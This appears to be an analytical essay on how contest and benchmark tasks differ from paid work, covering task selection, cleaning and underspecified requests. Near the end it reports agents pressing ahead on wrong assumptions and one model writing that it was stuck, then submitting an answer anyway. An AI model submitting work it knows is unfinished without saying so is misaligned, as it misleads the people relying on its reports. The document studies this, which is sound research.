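# How contest and benchmark tasks differ from economically valuable work

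## Contest problems, benchmark tasks and paid work

Developers and researchers judge AI systems largely by two sorts of task. A contest task is a problem set for a competition, with a fixed statement and a known solution. A benchmark task belongs to a fixed collection with a set scoring rule, which researchers use to score each new model. Economically valuable work, or paid work, is whatever a client or employer will pay for. Many people treat a high contest or benchmark score as a forecast about paid work, but so far that forecast has been hard to reconcile with what has happened.

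At the latest World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), held in Baku on 4 September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. An OpenAI system solved all twelve, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5, released the month before, solved eleven, and Willison (2025) notes that an experimental model solved the last and hardest. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, enough for second place among the university teams, according to Lin and Cheng's *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025). The organisers confirmed that they had accepted Gemini's solutions, but did not examine the system that produced them.

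In mathematics, the main source for AI results is the companies themselves. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, each announced a perfect score at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Seven of the 666 human entrants also got full marks. Xiaohongshu says it sent its solutions to the organisers for grading, according to an AFP report in HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). A year earlier, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 (Richard Chen, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026).

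Compared with results like these, the effect of AI on output and employment has looked small, though close observers disagree about that. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at the research organisation Epoch AI, discussed the gap on the Epoch AI podcast, using the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that a web search alone will not answer. He said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would manage such questions, he would have predicted far bigger economic effects than the world saw when systems were getting about half of them right. His colleague Greg Burnham was less troubled. He pointed to the vast sums going into AI systems and to growing revenue from customers, and suggested that the benchmarks had correctly indicated that something big was coming, if not its shape or timing. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports a polling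 result consistent with either view, that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

### Four tasks side by side

Problem 1 of the 2026 IMO takes only a few lines to state. In Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026), the problem starts with 2026 integers greater than 1 on a blackboard. In each move, Confucius picks two of the numbers, m and n, both greater than 1, and replaces them with their greatest common divisor, gcd(m, n), and their least common multiple divided by that divisor, lcm(m, n)/gcd(m, n). He repeats this for as long as he can. The official paper, the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 Problems* (2026), asks for a proof that exactly one number greater than 1 remains after finitely many moves, whatever Confucius chooses, and a proof that its value does not depend on his choices. For example, if the board held only 4 and 6, the pair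 would become 2 and 6, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 6, leaving 6 as the only number greater than 1.

The first proof is short. Each move divides the product of all the numbers on the board by gcd(m, n). If the gcd is greater than 1, the product shrinks. If the gcd is 1, the product stays the same but one more number becomes a 1, and Confucius can never change a 1. Neither can happen forever, and every move leaves at least one number above 1, so play stops with exactly one number above 1. Someone new to the problem can check this proof using only the problem statement. At the olympiad, two judges mark each script against an extensive rubric, which they amend when they meet arguments it didn't anticipate, and disputed marks go to discussion.

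Problem C at the 2025 ICPC finals concerned a network of ducts feeding a set of reservoirs. Each duct may be open, shut or partly open, and the task is to find the setting that fills all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. There are infinitely many settings, so a program cannot try them all. According to Lin and Cheng, Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value and, for any given set of priorities, could find the best setting by dynamic programming, which builds a solution from solutions to smaller subproblems. It then used the minimax theorem from game theory to replace the original question with the easier one of finding the priorities that make the resulting flow most constrained. No university team solved the problem. In the contest, a team receives a written problem statement and submits a program, which an official judge accepts or rejects, and only a perfect solution earns points.

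MirrorCode is a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In each task, the solver has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy of the original, which it can run on any input to see the output. The new program must reproduce the original's output exactly. One of the originals has about 16,000 lines of code and converts CommonMark, a formal version of the Markdown notation for formatting text, into web pages. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to rebuild it without AI, though he called this guess very speculative. AI systems could already rebuild it before the benchmark came out.

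The fourth task is a freelance commission from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from real jobs on the platform Upwork. The solver receives the client's brief and must produce a finished product, usually visual or audio. Burnham's example was a logo drawn in the graphics program Inkscape. The client decided whether the human freelancer's original work was good enough. Graders compare an AI's version with that accepted work and judge whether it would probably have satisfied the client.

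### Four properties that usually travel together

The contest problems have four properties that the commission has only in part, if at all. A task is *well specified* if its statement fully defines what counts as done. It is *self-contained* if the statement and its files include everything needed to do it, so the solver does not have to ask anyone or know the organisation behind the task. It has an *answer key* if a stored answer, test suite or rubric can score the result without fresh judgement. It is *guaranteed solvable* if the solver knows beforehand that a solution exists and is within reach.

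| Task | Well specified | Self-contained | Answer key | Guaranteed solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2026, Problem 1 | Yes | Yes | A rubric, which judges amend as they mark | Yes |
| ICPC 2025, Problem C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MirrorCode, CommonMark | Yes, with the original program to settle doubts | Yes | Yes | A solution exists; whether it is within reach is for the solver to find out |
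| Freelance logo | In part; the client's taste fills the gaps | Sometimes | No | Usually, though nobody promises it |
| Open mathematical conjecture | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |

The last row shows that a task can have some of these properties without the others. A conjecture may be as precise as any olympiad problem even though nobody knows whether a proof exists or whether anyone alive could find it. Some open problems can also be checked automatically. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch benchmark, mathematicians contribute questions they cannot answer, each with a program that can verify a solution. Other tasks are self-contained but have no answer key that a machine can apply. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of office tasks, the solver gets the documents it needs, but human experts judge the result.

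The AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming contest in Japan, has an algorithm division, in which contestants must compute exact solutions, and a heuristic division, in which they try to score as high as they can on an open-ended task. In 2025 an OpenAI model led the heuristic division for most of its ten hours before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reported that OpenAI won both divisions in July 2026. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its heuristic score. So AI systems can beat the best people at tasks with no single right answer, provided that each attempt gets a score. Paid work may lack such a score, for example when a client can judge the result only by looking at it.

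### Reitman and Simon on ill-structured problems

Researchers were arguing about this difference long before AI systems could enter olympiads. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, credits the psychologist Walter Reitman with the first extensive discussion of what Reitman called ill-defined problems. Reitman had studied a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. Almost the only requirement at the start was that the result be a fugue, which Reitman called an open constraint, meaning one that is incompletely specified. The other requirements appeared as each decision slightly changed the problem.

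Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, asked whether such problems lay beyond the methods of his field. He began with six characteristics that people had proposed as marks of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing a proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. A "problem space" can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
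3. The same space can represent the permitted moves.
4. It can also represent any knowledge that the solver might acquire along the way.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the results of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this holds with a practicable amount of computation, and not merely in principle.

The first of these is close to an answer key, and the next three cover much of what "well specified" and "self-contained" mean. Nothing on the list corresponds to guaranteed solvability, and Simon remarks in passing that many properly formulated problems may have no solution.

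Hardly any problem meets all six criteria. Even chess fails. A best move exists in principle, but real players have to rely on approximate evaluations, and every reply from the opponent changes the problem. Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague and fluid. He thought it was hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a solver.

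Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family, perhaps the number of rooms, and a budget, "which the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2" before accepting it. No test exists for the finished design. The architect breaks the house into parts, and each part brings further requirements to mind. Thinking about the heating, for instance, prompts the architect to recall what temperature the rooms should hold and how cold the winters get, which turns the heating into an ordinary engineering problem. Simon called this process well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. He found the same pattern in an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, where about fourteen departments each worked on a fairly well-structured problem and met to settle conflicts.

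With this method, a later decision can undo an earlier one without anyone noticing, so a design may pass its final check and still violate a requirement that it met a month before. Simon still thought that AI could work this way without a fundamentally new mechanism, if it had a much larger memory and better ways of drawing on it. In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Stephen K. Reed returned to the claim after four decades of further research and largely agreed with Simon. He concluded that the same principles apply to puzzles and to design problems, but that they apply differently as problems become less structured.

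Simon's optimism looks better now than it did in 1973, because language models have an enormous memory to draw on. But he also conceded that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem, and only a fraction into solving it afterwards. In a contest, the person who sets the problem has already structured it. The architect finds many of the missing requirements in memory or in a handbook, and a model may well do the same. But the Admiralty's requirements were spread across fourteen departments, and a model cannot recall something that a department head knows and has never written down.

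### Overstated scores and uneven training

The four properties could open a gap between scores and economic effect in two ways, and it helps to keep them separate.

The first concerns measurement. A score may be accurate for tidy tasks and still overstate what the same system can do when part of the problem statement is missing or no answer key exists. Burnham's advice on GPQA follows from this. A high score means that the model will probably solve a self-contained graduate-level science problem, but GPQA wasn't designed to measure how much that helps a working scientist. An experimenter can test for such overstatement by removing one of the properties from a task and running the same model again.

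The second is a matter of training. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each attempt and rewards the correct ones. This requires tasks that a program can check, and programming contests supply many of them. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, started from 22,000 curated problems. On the problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, the smaller of two models improved from 130 points to 291 after training that included reinforcement learning. Its score rose to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, when it also used a procedure that generates, evaluates and refines many solutions during the contest. A larger system, which learned from the problems by supervised fine-tuning alone (imitating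 worked examples), took the 2026 contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. An equivalent training set for logo design would be far harder to assemble, because it would need thousands of briefs, each with a program that could tell whether the client would be pleased.

If training is the cause, ability has grown unevenly, and even a fair test of logo design would show slower progress. Detecting this requires tracking successive models on tasks with and without the properties. Both causes may also be present at once.

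The training problem is less serious the further skills spread beyond the tasks on which a model trained. There is good evidence that they spread some way. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed it had not trained its systems specifically for each competition. Epoch AI finds that models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, and that they do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. In both of Epoch's cases, though, the subject changes but the answers can still be checked. Epoch AI still lists as an open question whether skill carries over equally well to work that is hard to verify.

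## How tasks are chosen and cleaned before a model attempts them

Few problems start out well specified, self-contained, scorable and certain to have a solution. Contest organisers and benchmark designers discard candidates that lack one of these properties and repair those that nearly have them all. Designers who start with real paid jobs do the same, so a model's score describes its performance only on the jobs they kept, with any repairs they made.

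### Contest problems

Every participating country except the host may propose problems for the IMO, each with a solution. A committee in the host country checks the proposals and cuts them to a shortlist of about thirty. The jury, made up of the national team leaders, then votes to choose the six that contestants will see. Along the way, the committee and the jury drop problems that somebody recognises from an earlier competition, that rely on university mathematics, or that are too hard or too easy for the paper.

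A contest never includes a problem that its proposer cannot solve, however interesting it is, so contestants know that a solution exists. They also know that they are expected to find it within a four-and-a-half-hour session, so an approach that would need a month of calculation is almost certainly wrong.

In a programming contest, the person who sets a problem writes the statement and a reference solution. Testers on the judging team usually solve the problem independently, using only the statement. If two solutions disagree on some input, either one of them is wrong or the statement is ambiguous, and the setters fix this before the contest. They also prepare hidden test data and check that deliberately wrong or slow programs fail it. They rewrite or drop any problem that testers keep misreading.

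Contest organisers lose little by discarding an ambiguous problem, since they can always use another, but an employer can't discard a job just because two engineers read the request differently.

### Software faults that somebody has already fixed

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from issues, the bug reports and requests that programmers filed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and the text of an issue, and has to change the code to resolve it. The change counts as working if it passes unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour.

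The designers first filter tasks when they collect them. As Epoch AI points out, the designers include only issues whose fix the project's maintainers merged. Someone has therefore solved every task, and the maintainers thought it worth solving. The filter excludes reports that maintainers disputed, couldn't reproduce or left open for years, though maintainers have to deal with those too.

OpenAI added a second filter in August 2024. According to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company wanted a more reliable measure for its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track, among other things, how well models can act on their own. Unfair tests make a model look weaker than it is, and when measuring risk, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

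For the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 93 software developers reviewed candidate problems (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Three reviewers independently judged each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 (OpenAI, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). According to SWE-bench's page for the benchmark, the reviewers checked that the description was clear, the tests were correct, and the task could be completed with the information available. They were therefore selecting, almost explicitly, for the properties of contest problems.

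OwnYourAI, a website that summarises OpenAI's findings at second hand, reports that 68% of the 1,699 samples were filtered out. It says annotators flagged 38.3% (about 650) as underspecified and 61.1% (about 1,040) as having tests that might unfairly fail a valid solution. If every flagged sample was removed, at least three in ten samples must have had both faults, because the two percentages add up to 99.4%, about 31 points more than the share removed. A 68% cut would leave about 540 samples, so OpenAI seems to have left out a few dozen that had passed.

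Yet programmers had resolved every issue that OpenAI rejected, presumably because they knew the project or could ask the person who had reported the fault. The tests were unfair because programmers had written them to check a particular fix, and SWE-bench later used them to judge every possible fix. Much of what OpenAI removed was therefore ordinary work that is hard to score fairly and automatically.

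People who run the benchmark often trim it again. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 samples because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Some have tests that need network access, for example. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates that dropping the samples OpenAI left out would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard by only a tenth of a percentage point.

The tasks that remain after filtering are small. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers' own fixes in its sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study.

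### Office tasks and freelance commissions

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both aim to represent paid work, but their designers took opposite approaches to choosing tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) began with national statistics. It took the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP and selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, frequency and importance. A language model classified each task. This produced a list of 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.

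Experts with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, modelled on work products from their own careers. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A language model also screened the submissions and flagged any that looked like they would take only five minutes, though the experts could overrule it. One reviewer had to come from the same occupation and confirm that someone else in it could complete the task with the context provided, which all but guarantees that the task is self-contained.

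The experts who graded the results rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, about 8% as underspecified and the few others as overspecified. They were using the term loosely: the instructions only had to be about as clear and detailed as one would expect at work. The rating is good evidence that the tasks resemble clear requests. It does not show how often a request at work is that clear, and Patwardhan and colleagues themselves list precise specification as a limitation. In real life, they say, it often takes effort to work out the full context and decide what to do. They also left out:

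- manual and physical work;
- tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have but haven't written down;
- tasks that need proprietary software or personally identifiable information;
- tasks that involve communication between people.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with Upwork's 64 categories of freelance work and removed those that didn't meet their criteria, leaving 43 according to the main text and 45 according to the appendix. They excluded work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, or a team, such as project management. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that a web-based viewer could not display for judging, such as desktop software.

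The researchers then hired 358 freelancers, who sold them about 550 past projects for an average of $41 each. Several rounds of review left 207 usable projects, fewer than two in five. The researchers added a handful of commissioned pieces and unusual jobs, plus 33 projects whose creators they had found online. A final round of removals left 240 projects in 23 categories.

The researchers kept only projects with a human deliverable that a reasonable client would accept, which excluded commissions that ended in a dispute or a refund. Each brief also had to contain everything a solver would need. The professional who had done the job supplied the brief and the files, and the researchers asked them about anything missing or unclear. The researchers replaced blurred images with better ones, swapped real company names for invented ones and put each brief under three standard headings, but tried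 to keep the client's phrasing. In some projects, the freelancer had delivered features that the cleaned brief leaves out, and the researchers told evaluators to ignore them.

Cleaning a task after the work is done may remove more difficulty than it appears to. A freelancer who hands over a brief after finishing the job knows things they didn't know when they took it, such as how it turned out, which of the client's remarks mattered and which files were useless.

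Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that filtering slightly changed the mix of projects, but say the collection is still highly representative. They have some evidence for this, since the projects took people 28.9 hours on average, about the same as the average for 275 jobs completed by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers. But similar hours don't show that the excluded conversations with clients were unimportant, because two jobs can take equally long even if one includes ten hours of client calls.

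GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both exclude work that people do by talking to each other. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks lack wider business context, such as a company's policies or strategy. Brand and Burnham consider this less of a distortion for the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers normally know little about a client's organisation. That reasoning seems right for designing a logo but less convincing for the work of GDPval's account managers and government officials, who spend years learning how their organisations work.

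### Filters that make a benchmark harder

The filters described so far mostly make tasks tidier, which can cause benchmark scores to overstate what models can do. Some other filters cause scores to understate it.

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote the tasks, and a language model then helped revise them to make them harder for AI systems. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this made the tasks unrepresentative of actual work. The designers also filled the file system with material that the solver doesn't need, including duplicates and half-finished projects for other clients. Real offices have plenty of such clutter, so this change may well make the test more realistic. Rewriting a question because a model got it right is harder to defend as realistic, because real work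 includes many tasks that a model can do. A benchmark without them will understate how much of that work the model can handle.

The Remote Labor Index has a milder version of the same bias. Its designers dropped Content Writing and some related categories because AI could already complete many of the projects, which would therefore have provided little information. They did not remove individual projects for being easy. The rule about display, which Brand and Burnham think is the most notable of the selection criteria, explains why so much of the collection is video, animation, 3D modelling and graphic design. Models have been weaker at these than at text. Mazeika and colleagues compared their mix of work with Upwork's by counting Upwork's categories, and they acknowledge that a count of individual jobs would lean more towards software, which is one of the things AI systems do best.

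A low score on the Remote Labor Index calls for as much caution as a high score on SWE-bench Verified. The index's briefs are cleaner than real ones, which should raise scores, but it under-represents writing and programming, which should lower them, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### How much of the labour market the benchmarks cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined task selection across 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. The benchmarks test AI agents, systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser. The researchers compared the tasks with O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their work activities. They used a language model to classify a sample of 10,288 task descriptions by the kinds of work and skills involved, then checked 90 of these classifications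 by hand and found around 90% agreement.

Together the benchmarks touch 56.5% of the work domains in the classification and 85.4% of the skills. Those figures are generous, because a single task is enough to count a category as covered. The distribution is much more lopsided. Most of the effort goes into the computer and mathematical domain, chiefly programming, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Physical work explains some of the neglect elsewhere, but not all of it:

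| Domain | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Benchmark tasks similarly concentrate on the skills "getting information" and "working with computers", which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much it relies on the skill. Very few tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs do.

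Wang and colleagues attribute the emphasis on programming to "methodological convenience", because designers favour domains where they can easily write the instructions and verify the result. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. Benchmark designers also tend to know more about programming than about law, which could explain the emphasis too. Wang and colleagues also partly defend the emphasis, since software can perform tasks in many other fields and better programming may therefore speed up work that no programming benchmark covers.

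GDPval has the widest coverage of the 43, with 47.8% of domains and 58.5% of skills, but it covers only a small share of the tasks within each job. The 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly correspond to 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks in its O\*NET comparison, or about 14%. The experts rated those 220 tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for representativeness. That rating doesn't measure coverage, because a task can be typical of an accountant's work and still be one of thirty different things the accountant does.

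### What a score implies about the rest of the work

A little arithmetic shows how much the filter matters. Suppose that a share *s* of some body of work would pass the filter, and that a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of that part and a fraction *q* of everything else. Its success on the whole is

*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*.

A benchmark measures *p*. Without further evidence, *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall figure lies between *s* × *p* and *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*). The width of that range is 1 − *s*, whatever the score. The following table uses invented numbers, with the model scoring 80% on the benchmark throughout.

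| Share of work that passes the filter | Overall success if it fails everything else | If it manages 40% of the rest | If it manages all of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 76% | 82% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 20% | 16% | 48% | 96% |

In the top row, the benchmark score determines overall success to within ten points, but in the bottom row it barely narrows the range. The range can also be wide when the score is low. With a benchmark score of 5% and a filter that passes 20% of the work, overall success could be anywhere from 1% to 81%.

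SWE-bench is one of the few collections for which *q* can be estimated, because OpenAI ran the same model on it before and after cleaning. OwnYourAI gives GPT-4o's best scores as 16% on the original and 33.2% on the Verified subset. If 32% of the original tasks pass the filter and the Verified set is typical of those, GPT-4o must have scored about 8% on the rest, which is the estimate of *q*. This estimate is rough, and some of the failures behind it were due to the tests rather than the model, because many of the rejected tasks had tests that could fail correct code. A low *q* can therefore mean that the model does badly on untidy work or that such work is hard to score.

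For most paid work, nobody knows *s*, the share of jobs that would pass the selection. The Remote Labor Index kept 43 of 64 categories and then about 38% of the projects bought within them, or roughly a quarter overall. That figure can't serve as an estimate for the economy, or even for Upwork, because the categories differ in size and some projects failed for reasons such as poor image files. A proper estimate would weight each job by the hours or money it involves. Still, if the true share were near a quarter, the benchmark score alone would leave the overall success rate uncertain by about 75 percentage points.

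The formula also assumes that the model received the selected tasks unchanged, which is false wherever designers have repaired them. In another invented example, a model might complete 80% of a set of cleaned briefs but only 60% of the same briefs as clients first sent them. The correct *p* for predicting paid work would then be 60%, and using 80% would be an error even if the jobs chosen were perfectly representative.

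### Why designers filter anyway

Benchmark designers mostly have good reasons for preferring tidy tasks. Untidy work takes a long time to score. On GDPval, an expert needed more than an hour on average for each comparison between deliverables, whereas a computer can run SWE-bench's unit tests automatically. Tasks also need to be reproducible. Brand and Burnham found two public GDPval tasks that rely on web pages that are no longer accessible, and estimated that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has already passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. A task with a live client would be much harder to reproduce, because no client behaves the same way twice. It could also be unfair, since results would be hard to compare if one solver could call the client and another could not. The Remote Labor Index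 left out most legal work for privacy reasons.

In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI also offered a historical explanation. They argued that in 2016, people working on language models tended not to consider them candidates for economically useful tasks, because the models were too weak. A test built from real jobs would have been expensive, and every model would have failed it, so researchers at the time may have deliberately built simple, relatively cheap proxies. Models then improved faster than those researchers expected, and the proxies were still in use when people began to ask about economic effects.

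This explanation fits the older question-and-answer benchmarks well. It fits GDPval and the Remote Labor Index less well, because their designers set out to measure valuable work when models could already do some of it, and they spent heavily on experts and freelancers. They still removed conversations with clients and supplied the missing context, and weak models can't have been the reason by then. A designer who wants many people to attempt the same task and get comparable scores has to fix the task in advance, and so takes over the structuring that Simon counted as much of the effort.

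## Incomplete instructions, missing context and changing requirements

In paid work, the worker often has to structure the task, which a benchmark designer does in advance. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a fictional software commission that depends on which cancellations qualify for a refund. A few more invented details show how much has to happen before such a job looks like a benchmark task.

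Suppose a company running evening classes asks a freelance programmer for "something that sorts out our refunds". The programmer has to find out whether the program should send the money or only work out who is owed it. The owner replies that it should calculate refunds for approved cancellations, so the programmer needs to know who approves them. The programmer also has to find the data. The bookings are in an online calendar, the payments are in an export from the card processor, and the cancellations are in two spreadsheets, one of which the staff abandoned last spring.

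Some of the rules aren't in any file. The office manager has always refunded people who cancel because of illness, however late, and has never had a reason to write that down. Other rules conflict, such as the website's offer of a refund up to 48 hours before a class and the seven-day limit in the terms of sale. Somebody at the company has to choose between them, because the programmer can't settle it by reading more carefully. When the program is half written, the owner decides to offer late cancellers credit towards another class, and the programmer has to find every piece of code written on the assumption that a refund meant cash.

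By then, the programmer could write the job as a benchmark task: given these files, calculate what each customer is owed under the following rules. Completing that task might take an afternoon.

Researchers usually measure how much harder incomplete instructions make a job by taking a task that models can already do and deleting part of its description. In some experiments, they also let the model ask for the missing information.

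### Shorter prompts for office work

Patwardhan and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on GDPval's office tasks. They shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length in tokens (word fragments). The short prompts left out where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. Human experts judged GPT-5's work to be worse on the short prompts, and the model struggled especially to work out the context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public task set, so its win rates don't match those in GDPval's main results.

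This is a fairly mild test, because a solver could recover much of what the prompts left out by reading the files to find the data and guessing a sensible format. In the evening-class example, the programmer would have the right spreadsheets but no guidance. However, GPT-5 had nobody to ask. Professionals might also have done worse with the short prompts, but Patwardhan and colleagues report no comparison with them. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 needed the detail, but not that it needed more detail than a person would.

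### Deleting details from software issues

The loss is easier to measure in software, because unit tests score every attempt the same way. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with the clearly described issues in SWE-bench Verified and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one as a vaguer summary. It then tested coding agents in three settings: with the full issue, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user the agent could question. GPT-4o also played the user. It was given the full issue and told which files needed changing, and if a question went beyond that, it replied that it didn't have the information.

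All six models did better when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, with relative gains of up to 74%, but none did as well as with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information success rate, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The researchers had to require the models to ask questions to get these results. Without that instruction, the models started work on most issues without asking any.

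Some models also made poor use of the answers. Qwen 3 Coder solved 52% of the issues when it got the locations of the relevant files from the user and 55% when it didn't. Its logs show that it would search the code for the locations even after the user had given them.

The summaries were probably vaguer than most poor bug reports. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally underspecified issues contained more error messages, code fragments and links than the summaries did. Their method may therefore overstate how much a typical vague report hurts performance. It could also understate the effect, because Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps correctly from what it already knew about these well-known projects, which it couldn't do with a private company's code.

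In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) later tested the effect of removing particular kinds of information. They used reviewers' comments on 112 badly underspecified SWE-bench issues to sort the gaps into six kinds, such as missing error messages, unclear expected behaviour and unstated software versions. They then had GPT-5 rewrite clear issues so that each lacked one to three of these kinds of information. Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight coding model, resolved 43.8% of the full issues and 23.7% of the incomplete versions. Missing error information seemed to do the most harm, though the estimates were too uncertain to rank the six kinds with confidence.

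The researchers also trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions on the coding agent's behalf. Its questions brought the agent's success rate to 36.8%, about 88% of the rate with full information. GPT-5's questions helped just as much, but it asked an average of 5.1 per issue, compared with 3.0 for the small model. Beyond some point, more questions often made no difference or lowered the success rate. Some of them were about things that no user would know, such as the internal state of a cache. The owner of the evening-class company, for example, can say who approves a cancellation but not how the card processor's software stores it.

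### Noticing that something is missing

Telling an agent to ask questions reveals that something may be missing, and clients don't usually point out that their requests are vague. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask questions when they need to but aren't required to. They took 300 tasks, half database queries and half software changes, and had annotators plant three to five gaps in each. One query refers to "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Another is for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south. Missing details made up 42% of the gaps, ambiguities 36% and contradictions 22%.

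The agents had a tool for questioning a simulated human, who supplied a deliberately omitted detail if an agent asked about it. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, agent decides when to ask | Software, full information | Software, agent decides when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
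| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops are much larger than those on SWE-bench issues, and the benchmark's design explains a good part of the difference. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking, and they made sure that a single unfilled gap was enough to fail it. Claude Opus 4.6 got answers about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which might have been enough for a usable result in ordinary work, but it still failed most of the tasks. The simulated human was also less helpful than most colleagues, because it answered anything off its list with "irrelevant question", when a person might have mentioned what the agent should have asked. The table is therefore a poor guide to how often these models would fail on real requests.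 It is better evidence that they often don't ask for information they need, or ask badly, even when they have a working way to ask.

OpenAI's two models usually failed to detect missing information and went ahead on a wrong assumption. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway.

Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases, it successfully asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61% with access. The programmer in the evening-class example has the same problem, because nobody would think to ask which spreadsheet is current before finding two of them.

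### Questions to a client before the work starts

SWE-Clar comes closer to a complete commission. Li and colleagues, some of whom work at Upwork, built 100 tasks from software jobs on the platform that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and a folder of files. It can inspect the files and question a simulated client without limit, but must then write the software without further help. It passes a task only if the software passes every acceptance test.

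When the nine models could ask the client questions, they passed between 39% and 67% of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed the most. Li and colleagues also tested two of the cheaper models without a client, and again with the complete requirements supplied at the start.

| | No client | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
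| GPT-5.6 Luna, individual requirements met | 38% | 83% | 93% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, individual requirements met | 36% | 78% | 91% |

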